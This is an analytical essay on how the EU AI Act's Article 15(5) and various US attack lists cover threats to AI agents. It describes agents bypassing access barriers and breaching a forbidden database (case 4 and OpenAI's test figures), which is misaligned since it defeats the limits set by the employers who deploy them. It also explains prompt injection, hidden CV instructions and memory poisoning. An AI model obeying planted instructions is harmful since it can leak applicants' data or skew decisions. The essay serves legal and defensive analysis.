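# Listed attacks and technology-neutral duties in AI law: how each kind of wording ages

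## What AI agents changed about the attacks that law must cover

Legislators who want artificial intelligence (AI) systems to be secure can write the requirement in two ways. They can name the attacks that a system must withstand, or they can state how secure it must be and leave the attacks unnamed. In simplified form the two look like this:

> A provider shall take measures against data poisoning, model poisoning and adversarial examples.

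> A provider shall ensure a level of security appropriate to the risks.

The first sentence is an enumerated list. Such a list is closed if it covers only the items it names, and illustrative if the items are only examples. The second is a general duty, which requires a result or a level of care. It is also technology-neutral, meaning it regulates a function or an effect without naming a technique. The European Union's 2024 AI Act contains a version of each sentence in a single article.

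An engineer can immediately turn a legal list of attacks into a test plan. A technology-neutral duty gives her much less to work with, but it does not go out of date when somebody invents a new attack. That advantage matters more the faster attacks change. Attacks on AI changed a good deal while the AI Act was still going through the legislature, mainly because developers began to build systems that take actions as well as answer questions.

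### Attacks on a model

The attack names in the first sentence come from adversarial machine learning, the study of how people can manipulate systems that learn from data. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sets out the vocabulary that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses. It sorts attacks by, among other things, the attacker's goal and the stage of the system's life when the attack occurs. A program that scores job applications can illustrate these categories.

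Suppose a vendor trains the program on past hiring decisions. An attacker who slips false records into that data commits data poisoning. The program learns from the false records, and the resulting error affects everyone it scores afterwards. In model poisoning, the attacker tampers with the model itself, for instance by altering a ready-made component that the vendor downloads and builds on. Once the program is in use, an attacker can give it an adversarial example, which is an input changed, often in a way no human would notice, so that a trained model gets it wrong. Vassilev and colleagues mention altered images that caused vision systems to classify stop signs as speed limit signs.

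Confidentiality attacks extract information. An attacker who queries a trained model many times may work out whether a particular person's record was in the training data, or reconstruct parts of that data. In model extraction, the attacker copies the model by collecting enough of its answers to build a substitute. Vassilev and colleagues class this as a privacy attack.

All of these attacks target a model. The damage is a wrong output or the loss of something the model contains. For a program that only scores applications, that covers most of what can go wrong.

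### What tools and memory add

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) defines agents as systems that act on their own to pursue complex goals, with limited human supervision. Most current agents consist of a language model and software that lets it use tools, for example to browse the web, send email or run code. Many also have a memory, which they write to in one session and read back in a later one. This memory is separate from the training data and keeps changing after the vendor has delivered the product.

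The attack most closely tied to agents is prompt injection, in which someone places instructions in material that a model reads so that it follows the attacker instead of its user. It works because a language model receives the developer's rules, the user's request and the contents of any document as one run of text, and has no fully reliable way to tell which parts are commands. The injection is indirect when the instructions are in a document, an email or a web page. NIST also calls this agent hijacking. Prompt injections and adversarial examples are both inputs built to make a model go wrong, and the boundary between them is blurred. But an adversarial example in the older sense exploits a statistical quirk in the model, whereas an injected instruction is usually plain language that a person could understand.

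Tool use makes an injected instruction far more serious. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives the example of an email with hidden text telling the reader to forward a month of internal messages. A user asks an agent to summarise the inbox, and the agent forwards the messages as if the user had requested it. The attacker does not need to choose a victim, since the same email works on every vulnerable agent that opens it. Anthropic says any agent that can both read private data and act for its user is exposed. *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026) reports an incident outside the laboratory in which an agent read a web page containing hidden instructions, took its user's login credentials and sent them to an outside server.

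In the second half of such an attack, which security specialists call tool misuse, the agent uses a tool it legitimately has for a purpose its user never wanted. The attacker does not need to steal a password or break any software first, because the agent already has the necessary permissions. The user may never find out, because most people look only at an agent's final reply, which can be an ordinary summary of the inbox.

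An agent's memory can delay the effect of an attack. In memory poisoning, an attacker gets false or hostile content into the agent's store, where it stays until a later task retrieves it. By then the attacker's message may be long gone, and the person harmed may have had no contact with the attacker. Memory poisoning differs from data poisoning in who can carry it out. It can be enough to write to an agent that takes notes, whereas poisoning training data requires access to the vendor's data before or during training. The planted content can be an instruction or just a false statement. There are few public measurements of this kind of attack, though the security company Reco treats memory as a separate entry point in its tests, alongside the user's message and the output of tools.

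### The attacks and the AI Act on one calendar

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The software developer Simon Willison introduced the term "prompt injection" on his blog seventeen months later, in September 2022. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and agents came into wide use during 2025 and 2026; Gardhouse and colleagues now describe them as mainstream. The Act's duties for high-risk systems, the listed products and uses that must meet its main safety requirements, do not yet apply. After a postponement in 2026, they will start in December 2027 for some systems, more than six years after the Commission's proposal, and in August 2028 for others.

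Gardhouse and Oueslati argue that legislators could not have considered the risks of agents, because capable agents came after the drafting. That seems right for agents, but it is too generous to legislators on prompt injection. The term had been in circulation for fifteen months when the EU institutions reached political agreement on the Act in December 2023, and for almost two years when the Act entered into force. Still, legislators could not easily have foreseen how much prompt injection would matter once models had access to email accounts.

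### How often injected instructions succeed

Developers have put a lot of work into resisting these attacks, and it has helped. The best-known measure of resistance grew out of public competitions that the security company Gray Swan held with government AI institutes and several developers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final reply gave no sign of it. Attacks succeeded against all 13 models, at rates between 0.5% and 8.5%.

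Gray Swan then turned successful attacks from its competitions into a benchmark for newer models. In September 2026, Anthropic published results for a version with 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, chosen because they tended to work on more than one model. The attacks aimed at irreversible harm, such as leaking private data, destroying data or making unwanted payments. Against Claude Fable 5.1, a single attempt succeeded 0.1% of the time, and at least one of 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time. The 15-attempt figure was 9.2% for the strongest model from another company, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, and between 24% and 53% for most of the others. On a nearly identical set of attacks, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% for its predecessor.

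Fable 5.1 was weakest when it operated a computer through the screen, as a person would. Its 15-attempt figure was 4.1% there, compared with 0.3% for coding and 0.0% for other tool use. Fifteen attempts is also a small number, since an employer that receives several hundred applications for one job gives several hundred strangers a chance to address its agent.

These figures measure resistance to known attacks, and they change when the attacks change. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reported a 15-attempt attack success rate of 2.0% for Claude Opus 5 on the Gray Swan benchmark, and no successful attacks in Anthropic's 129 browser scenarios. In Anthropic's September results, the same model's rate on the benchmark was 4.8%. The benchmark had gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks in the meantime, which is the most likely reason for the rise.

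Attackers who adapt do better still. Anthropic also reports a test with an automated attacker that had trained on the test scenarios and had 200 tries at each. It got through to Fable 5.1 at least once in 31 of 40 coding scenarios, and in 18 of 40 when Anthropic switched on its detectors for injected instructions. Anthropic points out that these conditions favour the attacker, since a real one seldom knows the target so well or gets so many tries. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) likewise finds that a more capable automated attacker can still get models to follow planted instructions, even though attacks from the public competition succeed less than 1% of the time against some of the newest models.

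None of these findings show how often such attacks happen in practice, and Dziemian and colleagues say so of their own results, which they call an upper bound on what a single-turn attack can do. The findings do show that resistance to past attacks is weak evidence that a system will resist new ones. Willison (2026) would still not deploy an agent where an injection could cause irreversible damage, even after some 6,000 attempts on one AI assistant had all failed.

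### Four test cases

Recruitment is a good setting for comparing ways of wording a law, because the AI Act treats it as high-risk and the work is largely reading documents written by strangers with a stake in the outcome. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere et al., 2026) describes how current screening systems work. The software extracts information from CVs and job descriptions, converts it into a form that a computer can compare, scores each applicant against the job and produces a shortlist. A human recruiter makes the final decision.

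An employer might give this work to an agent that has a browser for checking facts, a mailbox for writing to applicants, and a memory for keeping notes from week to week.

1. A CV contains white text on a white background, telling the agent to rank this applicant first. A person who opens the file sees nothing odd. The agent reads the hidden line along with everything else and puts the applicant at the top of the shortlist.
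2. An applicant exchanges messages with the agent and plants a false note in its memory, to the effect that the employer no longer accepts a certain qualification. Over the following weeks the agent marks down other applicants who hold it.
3. An incoming message leads the agent to open the records of other applicants and then to email their contents to an outside address. The employer has permitted the agent to read records, and has permitted it to send email.
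4. Nobody attacks anything. The employer has told the agent not to use a particular database. The agent cannot finish a background check without it, finds a way in, and completes the task.

Case 1 is the closest to the older attacks because it needs neither tools nor memory, and the harm is a wrong ranking, which a simple scoring program could also produce. Academic publishing has a well-known parallel. Kurakin and colleagues mention that authors have hidden instructions in their papers asking AI reviewers for a favourable report.

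In case 2, the training data and the model stay as the vendor supplied them. The fault enters later, through normal correspondence, so an inspection on the day of delivery would not find it. The applicants who lose out would also struggle to discover it, because each sees only a rejection.

Checking each of an agent's actions separately would not prevent the leak in Case 3, because both actions would pass and the leak comes only from their combination. Kurakin and colleagues make the same point about their own experiments. The planted instructions in those experiments asked for harmless actions, but an attacker can combine steps that each look benign to produce a harmful result.

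Case 4 has no attacker, so there is no attack to name. It still belongs with the others because the employer suffers the same kind of harm, with an agent somewhere it should not be. OpenAI tested what its models do when they meet a barrier, such as an access-denied message, during office tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around the barrier in 64% of runs, and the newer GPT-6 Astra did so in 19%. The tasks were mostly low-stakes, and OpenAI ran them without the outer safeguards it uses in its products, many of which would plausibly have stopped the workarounds. Even so, 19% is a high rate for behaviour that no outsider has to provoke.

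## Lists of attacks: how Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act applies to agents

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure. Article 15(5) combines a general security duty with a list of attacks that does not include prompt injection. Whether that omission matters depends on the list's form and on how a court would read it.

### Four forms of list

Lists of attacks take four main forms, and a word or two can turn one into another.

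| Form | Typical wording | An attack that the list omits |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | "In this Article, 'attack' means data poisoning or model poisoning." | Falls outside the rule |
| Illustrative | "attacks such as data poisoning" | Falls inside if it resembles the examples |
| Required minimum | "The measures shall include protection against data poisoning." | Needs no specific measure, though a wider duty may still cover it |
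| With a catch-all item | "data poisoning, model poisoning or any other manipulation" | Falls inside if the final words fit it |

Drafters often combine these forms. For example, they usually place a required minimum under a general duty, because the minimum sets the least that the duty requires.

When a law's wording is unclear, lawyers may apply an old rule of interpretation that naming some things may exclude others. If a café's sign bans dogs and cats, a customer can reasonably bring in a parrot. This inference is strong for a closed list but weak after "such as" or "include", because those words mean that the list is incomplete.

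Another rule is that general words take their meaning from the items next to them. A ban on "dogs, cats and other animals" covers parrots but not people, even though humans are biologically animals. In a list of attacks, this rule limits what a vague final item can cover.

Neither rule is decisive in EU law. The Court of Justice considers a provision's wording together with its context and the objectives of the legislation, a formula it used in *Merck* in 1983 and has often repeated. It can find evidence of those objectives in the recitals, the numbered paragraphs where legislators give their reasons before setting out the articles. Recitals are not strictly binding, as Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) point out in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*. A court also cannot stretch words indefinitely to serve a purpose, because a provider that breaches Article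 15 can be fined and is entitled to know beforehand what the law requires.

### The duty to resist interference

Article 15(5), quoted here from the European Commission's *Article 15*, has three parts. The first is a resilience duty in technology-neutral wording. High-risk systems must withstand "attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance" through weaknesses in the system.

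The duty in Article 15(5) covers only deliberate interference. Machine-learning researchers treat resistance to adversarial examples as a kind of robustness, but the AI Act treats it as cybersecurity. Nolte and colleagues read robustness in Article 15(4) as concerning unintentional errors and faults, and cybersecurity in Article 15(5) as concerning intentional acts, a division they call artificial. The EU's 2019 Cybersecurity Act includes accidental causes in its definition of cybersecurity, yet a certificate under that law can serve as evidence that a system meets Article 15.

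"Unauthorised" is awkward to apply to attacks on a recruitment agent, because the employer has invited applicants to send it documents and messages. On a narrow reading, anyone who uses an open channel is authorised, and the duty would not protect the agent against its most likely attackers. It makes more sense to ask whether the person was authorised to do the particular act. An applicant is authorised to submit a CV but not to give the agent orders. Recital 76, in the version on artificialintelligenceact.eu, uses "malicious" instead of "unauthorised", which also directs attention to the person's intent.

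It is less clear whether Article 15(5) covers insiders, because a vendor's employee who tampers with the model is not obviously a third party. In their compliance toolkit for recruitment systems, Punzi and colleagues ask vendors to identify both internal and external threat actors. This is good security practice, but it goes beyond the wording of the duty.

The recital also protects more than the article does. It covers attempts to compromise a system's "security properties", which would include the confidentiality of data the system holds. The article covers only changes to use, outputs or performance. An attack that copied data but left the system's behaviour unchanged would fit the recital better than the article.

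### What counts as appropriate protection

The next part of Article 15(5) requires technical solutions that are "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". Nolte and colleagues take this to mean that the law does not expect complete protection, because nobody can anticipate every attack, and attackers adapt, so no defence is guaranteed to work even against a known attack. Which solutions are appropriate depends on the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art, and some risk may remain if it is acceptable.

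Nolte and colleagues also note that systems must be "as resilient as possible" against errors and faults, but only "resilient" against attacks. They suggest that legislators chose a slightly lower standard for attacks because a provider has less control over attackers than over its own mistakes.

For agents, this means one successful injection does not prove a breach of Article 15(5). No model in the public competitions resisted every attempt. But the state of the art changes, and the gap between the best and worst models is large. A vendor would have trouble calling its protection appropriate if its agent failed against half of a set of attacks that a competitor's agent almost always resisted.

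Article 15(5) refers only to technical solutions, whereas the EU's data protection regulation and its NIS 2 directive on cybersecurity also require organisational measures, as does Article 15(4) for robustness. This omission matters more for agents than for older software, because some of the best protections for an agent are organisational, such as a rule that a recruiter approves every email to an outside address. Nolte and colleagues find it unclear whether Article 15(5) requires providers to take such measures. They add that deployers, the organisations that use the system, must take organisational measures to follow the provider's instructions. In the recruitment example, the employer would have to adopt the approval rule if the vendor had written it into the instructions.

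### What the list gained between 2021 and 2024

The list is in the last part of Article 15(5), under which solutions for "AI specific vulnerabilities" "shall include, where appropriate," measures against certain named problems. The Commission's proposal of April 2021 already contained a shorter version of the list.

| | Proposal, 2021 | Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker alters (resilience duty) | Use, performance | Use, outputs, performance |
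| What the measures must do | Prevent, control | Prevent, detect, respond, resolve, control |
| Attacks on training | Data poisoning | Data poisoning, model poisoning |
| Attacks in use | Adversarial examples | Adversarial examples or model evasion |
| Attacks on secrecy | None | Confidentiality attacks |
| Final item | Model flaws | Model flaws |

The longer set of verbs strengthens the requirement. Under the proposal, a vendor could have met it with a good filter. Under the Act, the vendor must also detect an attack that gets past the filter and deal with the consequences. The added attacks are less forward-looking. Model poisoning and confidentiality attacks were already established research subjects, so the negotiators only brought the list up to date with existing research on models.

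A vendor could argue from this history that legislators meant to exclude prompt injection, because they revised the list after the attack had a name and still left it out. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, strengthens the argument. When it amended the Act in July 2026, agents were already in wide use. Legislators added new prohibited practices to Article 5, partly in response to technological developments, but did not change the wording of Article 15.

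The argument is still weak, because an omission from a list is evidence of intent only if the list was supposed to be complete, and the drafters wrote "shall include". The 2026 amendments also had a different aim, to simplify the Act's implementation. One of them, the new Article 42(3), does affect how vendors will meet Article 15. A high-risk system that also falls under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if it satisfies certain conditions in that law.

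### A required minimum with a vague last item

The list is therefore a required minimum. Nolte and colleagues also call it non-exhaustive, and the recitals support that reading. Recital 76 introduces its attacks with "e.g." and Recital 77 with "such as". Recital 76 also includes membership inference, which the article does not name. In this attack, someone works out whether a particular record was in the training data.

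The list sets a soft minimum, because "where appropriate" allows a vendor to argue that a listed measure does not suit its product. A vendor that has done nothing about data poisoning still needs to give a reason, while one that has done nothing about an unlisted attack can at least say that the attack is not on the list.

The last item on the list, "model flaws", is the only one that might work as a catch-all. Nolte and colleagues consider the term vague and find no established counterpart in machine-learning research. In ordinary software, a flaw is usually a bug caused by a coding error. The attacks earlier in the list instead exploit normal properties of a model that works as designed. Nolte and colleagues propose reading "model flaws" as flaws that let attackers exploit AI-specific vulnerabilities.

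On that reading, the term "model flaws" can cover prompt injection, which exploits a model's inability to reliably tell commands from content. Two things limit how much further the term can stretch. First, if every weakness were a model flaw, the rest of the list would be redundant, because adversarial examples exploit weaknesses too. Second, the term refers only to models, and the AI Act distinguishes a model from the system around it, which includes interfaces, databases and other components. An agent with too many permissions has a badly designed system, but its model may be sound.

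The list also applies only to AI-specific vulnerabilities, a term the Act does not define. Nolte and colleagues suggest treating a vulnerability as AI-specific if it would disappear when an engineer replaced the AI model with one that follows rules written by people.

### Hidden text in a CV

In case 1, an applicant uses white text in a CV to instruct the agent to rank them first. The closest item on the list is an input "designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". The CV is an input, and the applicant designed the hidden line to change the result, but it is doubtful whether the model made a "mistake". A vendor could argue that it made none, since it followed an instruction, as its developer had trained it to do.

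The Act defines performance as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose, which here is to rank applicants by how well they suit the job. A ranking that reflects a hidden command is wrong by that measure, even if the model followed the command correctly.

The CV would still fit rather well if the bracketed words after the phrase, "adversarial examples or model evasion", confined it to the technical meaning of those terms, as a vendor might argue. Like many adversarial examples, the CV is an ordinary input that someone has altered in a way people cannot easily detect, even if the alteration consists of readable language. Punzi and colleagues group the two in their toolkit, which lists adversarial examples and "white-fonting" together as examples in a question about whether the vendor has protocols for risks from input data.

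Whether the list applies to white-fonting depends on what the applicant hides. Some applicants hide keywords instead of instructions, hoping that software will count them. Hidden keywords would also fool a simple program that matches words by fixed rules, so by the replacement test the weakness is not specific to AI and the list does not apply. The list does apply to hidden instructions, because they have no effect on such a program. The resilience duty covers both tricks, which an applicant could combine in the same white paragraph.

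### A false note in memory

In case 2, an applicant gets the agent to record that the employer no longer accepts a certain qualification, which harms later applicants. This resembles data poisoning, but the note in the agent's memory does not meet the Act's definition of training data. That definition, linked from artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*, covers data used for training a system by "fitting its learnable parameters", which are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts. The note changes none of them, and it would become training data only if the vendor later used the notes to train a model.

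The note could instead count as an input, since the model reads it whenever the agent retrieves it. But it fits that category less well than the CV does. The agent may have written the note in its own words weeks earlier, and the model may then reason correctly from a false premise. Competent lawyers could easily disagree about whether such a model has made a "mistake".

Article 15(4) requires providers to address feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs, but only in systems that "continue to learn" after release. Nolte and colleagues understand this as learning that updates a model's parameters. On that reading, the requirement doesn't cover an agent that only writes notes and later reads them back, although this has the structure of a feedback loop. Nolte and colleagues allow that providers may have to address feedback loops in other systems under the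 general accuracy requirement in Article 15(1).

So case 2 rests mainly on the resilience duty. An outsider changed the agent's outputs, and the weakness was that the agent stored an applicant's claim about the employer's policy as if the employer had made it. These facts bring the case within Article 15(5), but the resilience duty doesn't indicate to the vendor that it should test the agent's memory.

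### A leak through permitted actions

In case 3, an incoming message leads the agent to read other applicants' records and email them to an outsider. Article 15(5) lists confidentiality attacks, which Nolte and colleagues explain in the usual machine-learning sense, as attempts to extract information about the training data or the model itself. The applicants' records are in the employer's database, not in the training data or the model, and the agent has permission to read them. Case 3 therefore doesn't fit that definition, though most people would call it an attack on confidentiality.

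The neighbouring items favour the technical meaning, since they all concern training data, models or the inputs to models. But one of the Act's aims is to protect people's fundamental rights, and the leak harms the applicants whichever file the data came from, which supports the everyday meaning. A court could reasonably adopt either meaning, though the technical one seems slightly more likely because the other attack names in the list are all terms of art.

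The message that started the leak is easier to classify because, like the CV, it is an input designed to make the model go wrong. The list therefore covers the message, but not the combination of permissions that made the damage possible. A vendor could install a good filter for hostile messages, tick that item off the list, and still leave the agent free to read any record and write to any address.

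The usual method of checking a system misses the same problem. Nolte and colleagues infer from the list that providers must assess each component separately and then combine the results, though they acknowledge that components can depend on one another. In case 3, every component might pass its own assessment. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) explain in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* that ordinary access control does not help either, because it can forbid a category of action, such as sending email, but does not take into account what the agent did beforehand.

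They propose a check that runs before every step. It uses the agent's identity, the steps so far, the proposed next step and some shared information about the organisation to estimate the probability that the step would break a policy. Depending on the result, the step goes ahead, pauses for a person's approval or stops. An email to an outside address might be allowed on most days but stopped if the agent had just opened confidential records. The paper contains no experiments, and Kaptein and Khan are affiliated with Kyvvu, a company developing such a product. But the proposal shows that a technical solution to case 3 is conceivable. If such checks became common, the requirement of "appropriate" solutions could oblige vendors to use them, even though nothing on the list requires them.

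### A workaround with no attacker

Case 4, in which the agent gets into a forbidden database to finish a background check, falls outside Article 15(5). The resilience duty applies only where there is a third party, and here there is none. The employer is the user, and the owner of the database is if anything a victim. The agent cannot be a third party to the system when it is the system's main part. Calling its behaviour a "model flaw" does not bring the case under Article 15(5), because the paragraph that lists model flaws is about defence against outsiders.

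The case fits most naturally under the robustness duty in Article 15(4), which requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults or inconsistencies. But Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act treats robustness mainly as a matter of backups and fail-safe mechanisms, and that it leaves the pursuit of goals in unintended ways largely out of scope.

Recital 75 gives some reason to be more optimistic. It describes robustness as resilience to "harmful or otherwise undesirable behaviour" that results from a system's limitations. Its possible solutions include mechanisms that safely interrupt a system operating outside predetermined boundaries. An agent in a forbidden database is plainly outside its boundaries. If a court accepted that, the vendor would face the stricter of the two standards, even though the problem appears on no list.

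### Two readings of the same paragraph

Commentators have reached seemingly opposite conclusions about how Article 15(5) applies to agents. Kaptein and colleagues describe an agent that retrieves a support ticket containing injected instructions and then discloses account data. They write that the Act requires resilience against attempts to alter a system's behaviour, and that this is "precisely such an attempt". Gardhouse and Oueslati write that the listed attacks reflect familiar threats rather than agent-specific ones such as prompt injection. In their longer paper with Kolt, Gardhouse and colleagues find the list "not well-suited to AI agents" because its items concern tampering at specific points and miss harm that builds up over many innocuous actions.

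Kaptein and colleagues rely on the resilience duty in Article 15(5) and do not discuss its list of attacks. Gardhouse and colleagues criticise the list, but they also consider Article 15 broad enough to address many forms of manipulation, and they note that the Act's risk-management duty in Article 9 fills part of the gap. Neither paper claims that ignoring prompt injection is lawful.

Kaptein and colleagues are right that Article 15(5) covers prompt injection. It falls under the resilience duty and, in a simple case like the hidden CV text, probably under the list as well. Gardhouse and Oueslati overstate the contrast between prompt injection and adversarial examples, since the Act's description of adversarial examples is broad enough to include some injections. But Gardhouse and colleagues are right that the list gives vendors little direction on memory and tools, where agents differ most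 from older systems.

That difference would matter in a dispute. Suppose an authority investigates the leak in case 3 and finds that the vendor tested its model for poisoning and adversarial inputs but never looked at combinations of permissions. If the list included that problem, the authority could simply ask for the measures against it. Because the list doesn't, the authority has to show what the state of the art was and why the vendor's protection fell short of it. The authority may well succeed, but the vendor has much more to dispute. The draft European standard on AI cybersecurity, prEN 18282, could narrow the dispute. No court can settle it soon, because the duty does not apply to recruitment systems until December 2027.

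### The case for having a list

The strongest reason for listing attacks as well as stating a general resilience duty is that the general terms around the list are unclear. Nolte and colleagues find several undefined or unclear terms in Article 15, including "lifecycle", "consistent" performance and robustness itself. The named attacks, by contrast, are well established in the research literature, and an engineer can look up how to carry them out and how to measure a system's resistance to them.

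The toolkit by Punzi and colleagues shows the difference by turning Article 15(5) into 21 questions for vendors. The questions based on the list of attacks are specific. They ask how the vendor spots unusual patterns in incoming data that might indicate poisoning, how it checks the integrity of ready-made components, and how it authenticates and logs model updates to keep out malicious weights. The questions based on the general wording are more open-ended. One asks whether the vendor has a cybersecurity strategy adapted to the system's context and risks, and tells the vendor to describe and justify it. A careless vendor can bluff more easily in answering that question than in answering one about how it authenticates model updates.

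A list also sets a minimum for companies that would otherwise do very little. In its 2021 impact assessment, quoted by Nolte and colleagues, the Commission conceded that businesses would have to make sure their products work in any case, but it still wanted accuracy and robustness requirements in the law so that "substandard operators need to improve their procedures". The same reasoning applies to security. Good vendors will protect their systems under almost any wording, but a bad vendor that only has to do what is appropriate can decide that poisoning is too unlikely to worry about. If the law names poisoning, the vendor at least has to defend that decision.

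The protection this floor gives depends on who built the system. Punzi and colleagues study a recruitment tool whose vendor uses another company's general-purpose model and does no training of its own. For that vendor, data poisoning and model poisoning mostly concern work done elsewhere, and it is entitled to only high-level documentation of that work. The Digital Omnibus strengthened suppliers' duties to cooperate, and vendors and suppliers must set out the necessary information and technical access in a written agreement. Many agents are products of this kind. Their vendors have duties to address the listed attacks on training they did not carry out, but only the general duty covers the memory and permissions they designed.

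## How quickly official lists of AI attacks change

Vendors of recruitment systems must comply with Article 15(5) from December 2027. Its list of attacks will then be four years old, counting from the political agreement on the Act. Whether that is old depends on how fast lists of AI attacks normally change. EU legislators have not changed the wording of their list since 2024, so it can't be used to measure that rate. But a US senator and two technical bodies have each published more than one version of a list, and comparing the versions gives a rough measure of how fast such lists age.

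In the counts below, an item is "kept" if the newer list has it under the same name, apart from trivial differences such as "supply chain" for "supply chain vulnerabilities". It is "renamed" if the newer list covers the same problem under another name, and "dropped" if nothing in the newer list clearly takes its place. An item in the newer list with no predecessor is "added". Changes of rank don't count. It is easy to check which names survived, but deciding whether a new name covers an old problem takes judgement, and the results are sensitive to those decisions.

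### Senator Warner's two bills

In May 2024 US Senators Warner and Tillis introduced the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, which would have made federal agencies adapt the public catalogues of software vulnerabilities to AI. The bill defined an AI security vulnerability in general terms, as a weakness that a third party could exploit to subvert a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability without authorisation, and then gave four examples after the words "such as". The bill lapsed, and in July 2026 Warner introduced a successor, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, with a longer list.

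| 2024 bill | 2026 bill |
|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Data poisoning |
| Evasion attacks | Evasion attacks |
| Privacy-based attacks | Privacy-based attacks |
| Abuse attacks | |
| | Model theft or extraction attacks |
| | Attacks that circumvent or degrade safety, alignment or access controls |
| | Attacks described in NIST's 2025 taxonomy "or successor publication" |

Over 26 months the list kept three items, dropped one and added three, while the wording of the general definition before it did not change. This suggests that general wording lasts longer, but the evidence is weak because nobody has ever had to apply either definition. Neither bill names prompt injection, though the term was already twenty months old when Warner introduced the first.

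The four examples in the 2024 bill probably came from NIST. Vassilev and colleagues published an earlier edition of their taxonomy in January 2024, which divided attacks on generative AI into evasion, poisoning, privacy and abuse. Warner's bill followed four months later and used almost exactly those words. NIST used "abuse" to mean repurposing a system for the attacker's own ends, for instance to produce hate speech or malicious code. Ten months after the bill was introduced, Vassilev and colleagues replaced that category in their 2025 edition with "misuse enablement", in which an attacker gets around the restrictions that a system's owner has placed on its outputs.

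Tracing the wording to its sources also makes the turnover look smaller. The new item on safety, alignment and access controls describes much of what NIST now calls misuse enablement, so one could fairly count it as "abuse attacks" under a longer name. Model extraction is not new either, since NIST's earlier edition treated it as a kind of privacy attack and the 2024 bill named privacy-based attacks. Counted this way, the only new element is the reference to NIST, which brings in indirect prompt injection and may bring in attacks that NIST adds later.

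### One taxonomy, several rates of change

NIST published its two editions fourteen months apart. Both treat predictive AI, which scores or classifies things, separately from generative AI, which produces text or images, and both begin with a short summary of the main attacks on each. The predictive AI summary lists evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks in both editions. For generative AI, NIST kept poisoning but replaced evasion, privacy and abuse attacks with direct prompting, in which the attacker is the system's own user, and indirect prompt injection.

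The section headings in the same two documents seem much more stable than the list of attacks on generative AI, which appears to lose three-quarters of its items in little more than a year. The earlier edition by Vassilev and colleagues already had separate sections on direct prompt injection, indirect prompt injection and supply chain attacks. The later edition keeps all three, one under a slightly different name, and adds two short sections at the same level, on the security of agents and on benchmarks. Of these two, the turnover table below counts only the section on agents, because benchmarks are tests, not attacks. The attackers' goals are nearly as stable, since availability, integrity and privacy remain and only "abuse" has a new name.

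The summary changed mostly in how it sorts attacks. The later version groups them by whether the attacker gets in through the training data, the user's own prompt or material that the model reads. A legislator who copied the earlier summary would have missed prompt injection, although the headings in the same document included it.

The 2025 edition gives each attack an identifier, which should make later comparisons easier because it can stay the same when the name changes. Names already vary within the edition, where number 018 is "prompt injection" in the index and "direct prompting attack" in the section that explains it. In June 2025 NIST reported an error on the first page of the index, to be corrected in a future revision. NIST's page for the 2025 edition mentions no successor, and the edition has now been current for 21 months, seven months longer than the one before it.

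The literature has grown faster than these modest changes suggest. A search for the earlier edition found more than 5,000 papers from 2021 and 2022. By July 2024, the total since 2021 was above 11,000. Most of that work evidently fitted under NIST's existing headings.

### The AI Act and a US defence statute

The United States also enacted a list of AI attacks in December 2025. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), part of the annual defence authorisation act, requires the Secretary of Defense to adopt a cybersecurity policy for the department's AI systems. The policy must address threats specific to AI, "including" seven that the section names. None of the seven shares a name with an item in Article 15(5), although the two laws were enacted only about eighteen months apart.

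| Section 1512 | Nearest item in Article 15(5) |
|---|---|
| Model serialization attacks | Model poisoning, at a stretch |
| Model tampering | Model poisoning |
| Data leakage | Confidentiality attacks |
| Adversarial prompt injection | Adversarial examples, in simple cases |
| Model extraction | Confidentiality attacks |
| Model jailbreaks | Adversarial examples, in part |
| Supply chain attacks | Data poisoning and model poisoning, in part |

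As the right-hand column shows, different names do not always mean different attacks. Extracting a model also attacks its confidentiality, and tampering with a model may well amount to poisoning it. Some of the names differ only because different fields use different terms. Vassilev and colleagues explain that traditional cybersecurity uses "confidentiality", while researchers in adversarial machine learning tend to use "privacy" for attacks on the secrecy of both training data and the model. The AI Act uses "confidentiality", while Warner's bills use "privacy".

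Prompt injection and jailbreaks, in which a user gets a model to ignore its restrictions, do reflect newer systems, since both depend on a model that follows instructions in ordinary language. Section 1512 lists both, so the department doesn't have to argue, as a vendor under the AI Act might, about whether a model that obeyed a planted instruction made a "mistake".

Developers save a trained model as a file, and some common file formats allow the file to run code when somebody opens it. In a model serialization attack, an attacker publishes a useful-looking model that takes over the computer of whoever loads it, much as an infected email attachment would. NIST's earlier edition had a heading for these attacks. The 2025 edition does not, probably because it covers only attacks that exploit the statistical nature of machine learning, and serialization attacks exploit the file format. NIST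 narrowed its scope without finding that the attack had stopped working. Nine months later, Congress put serialization attacks first in its list.

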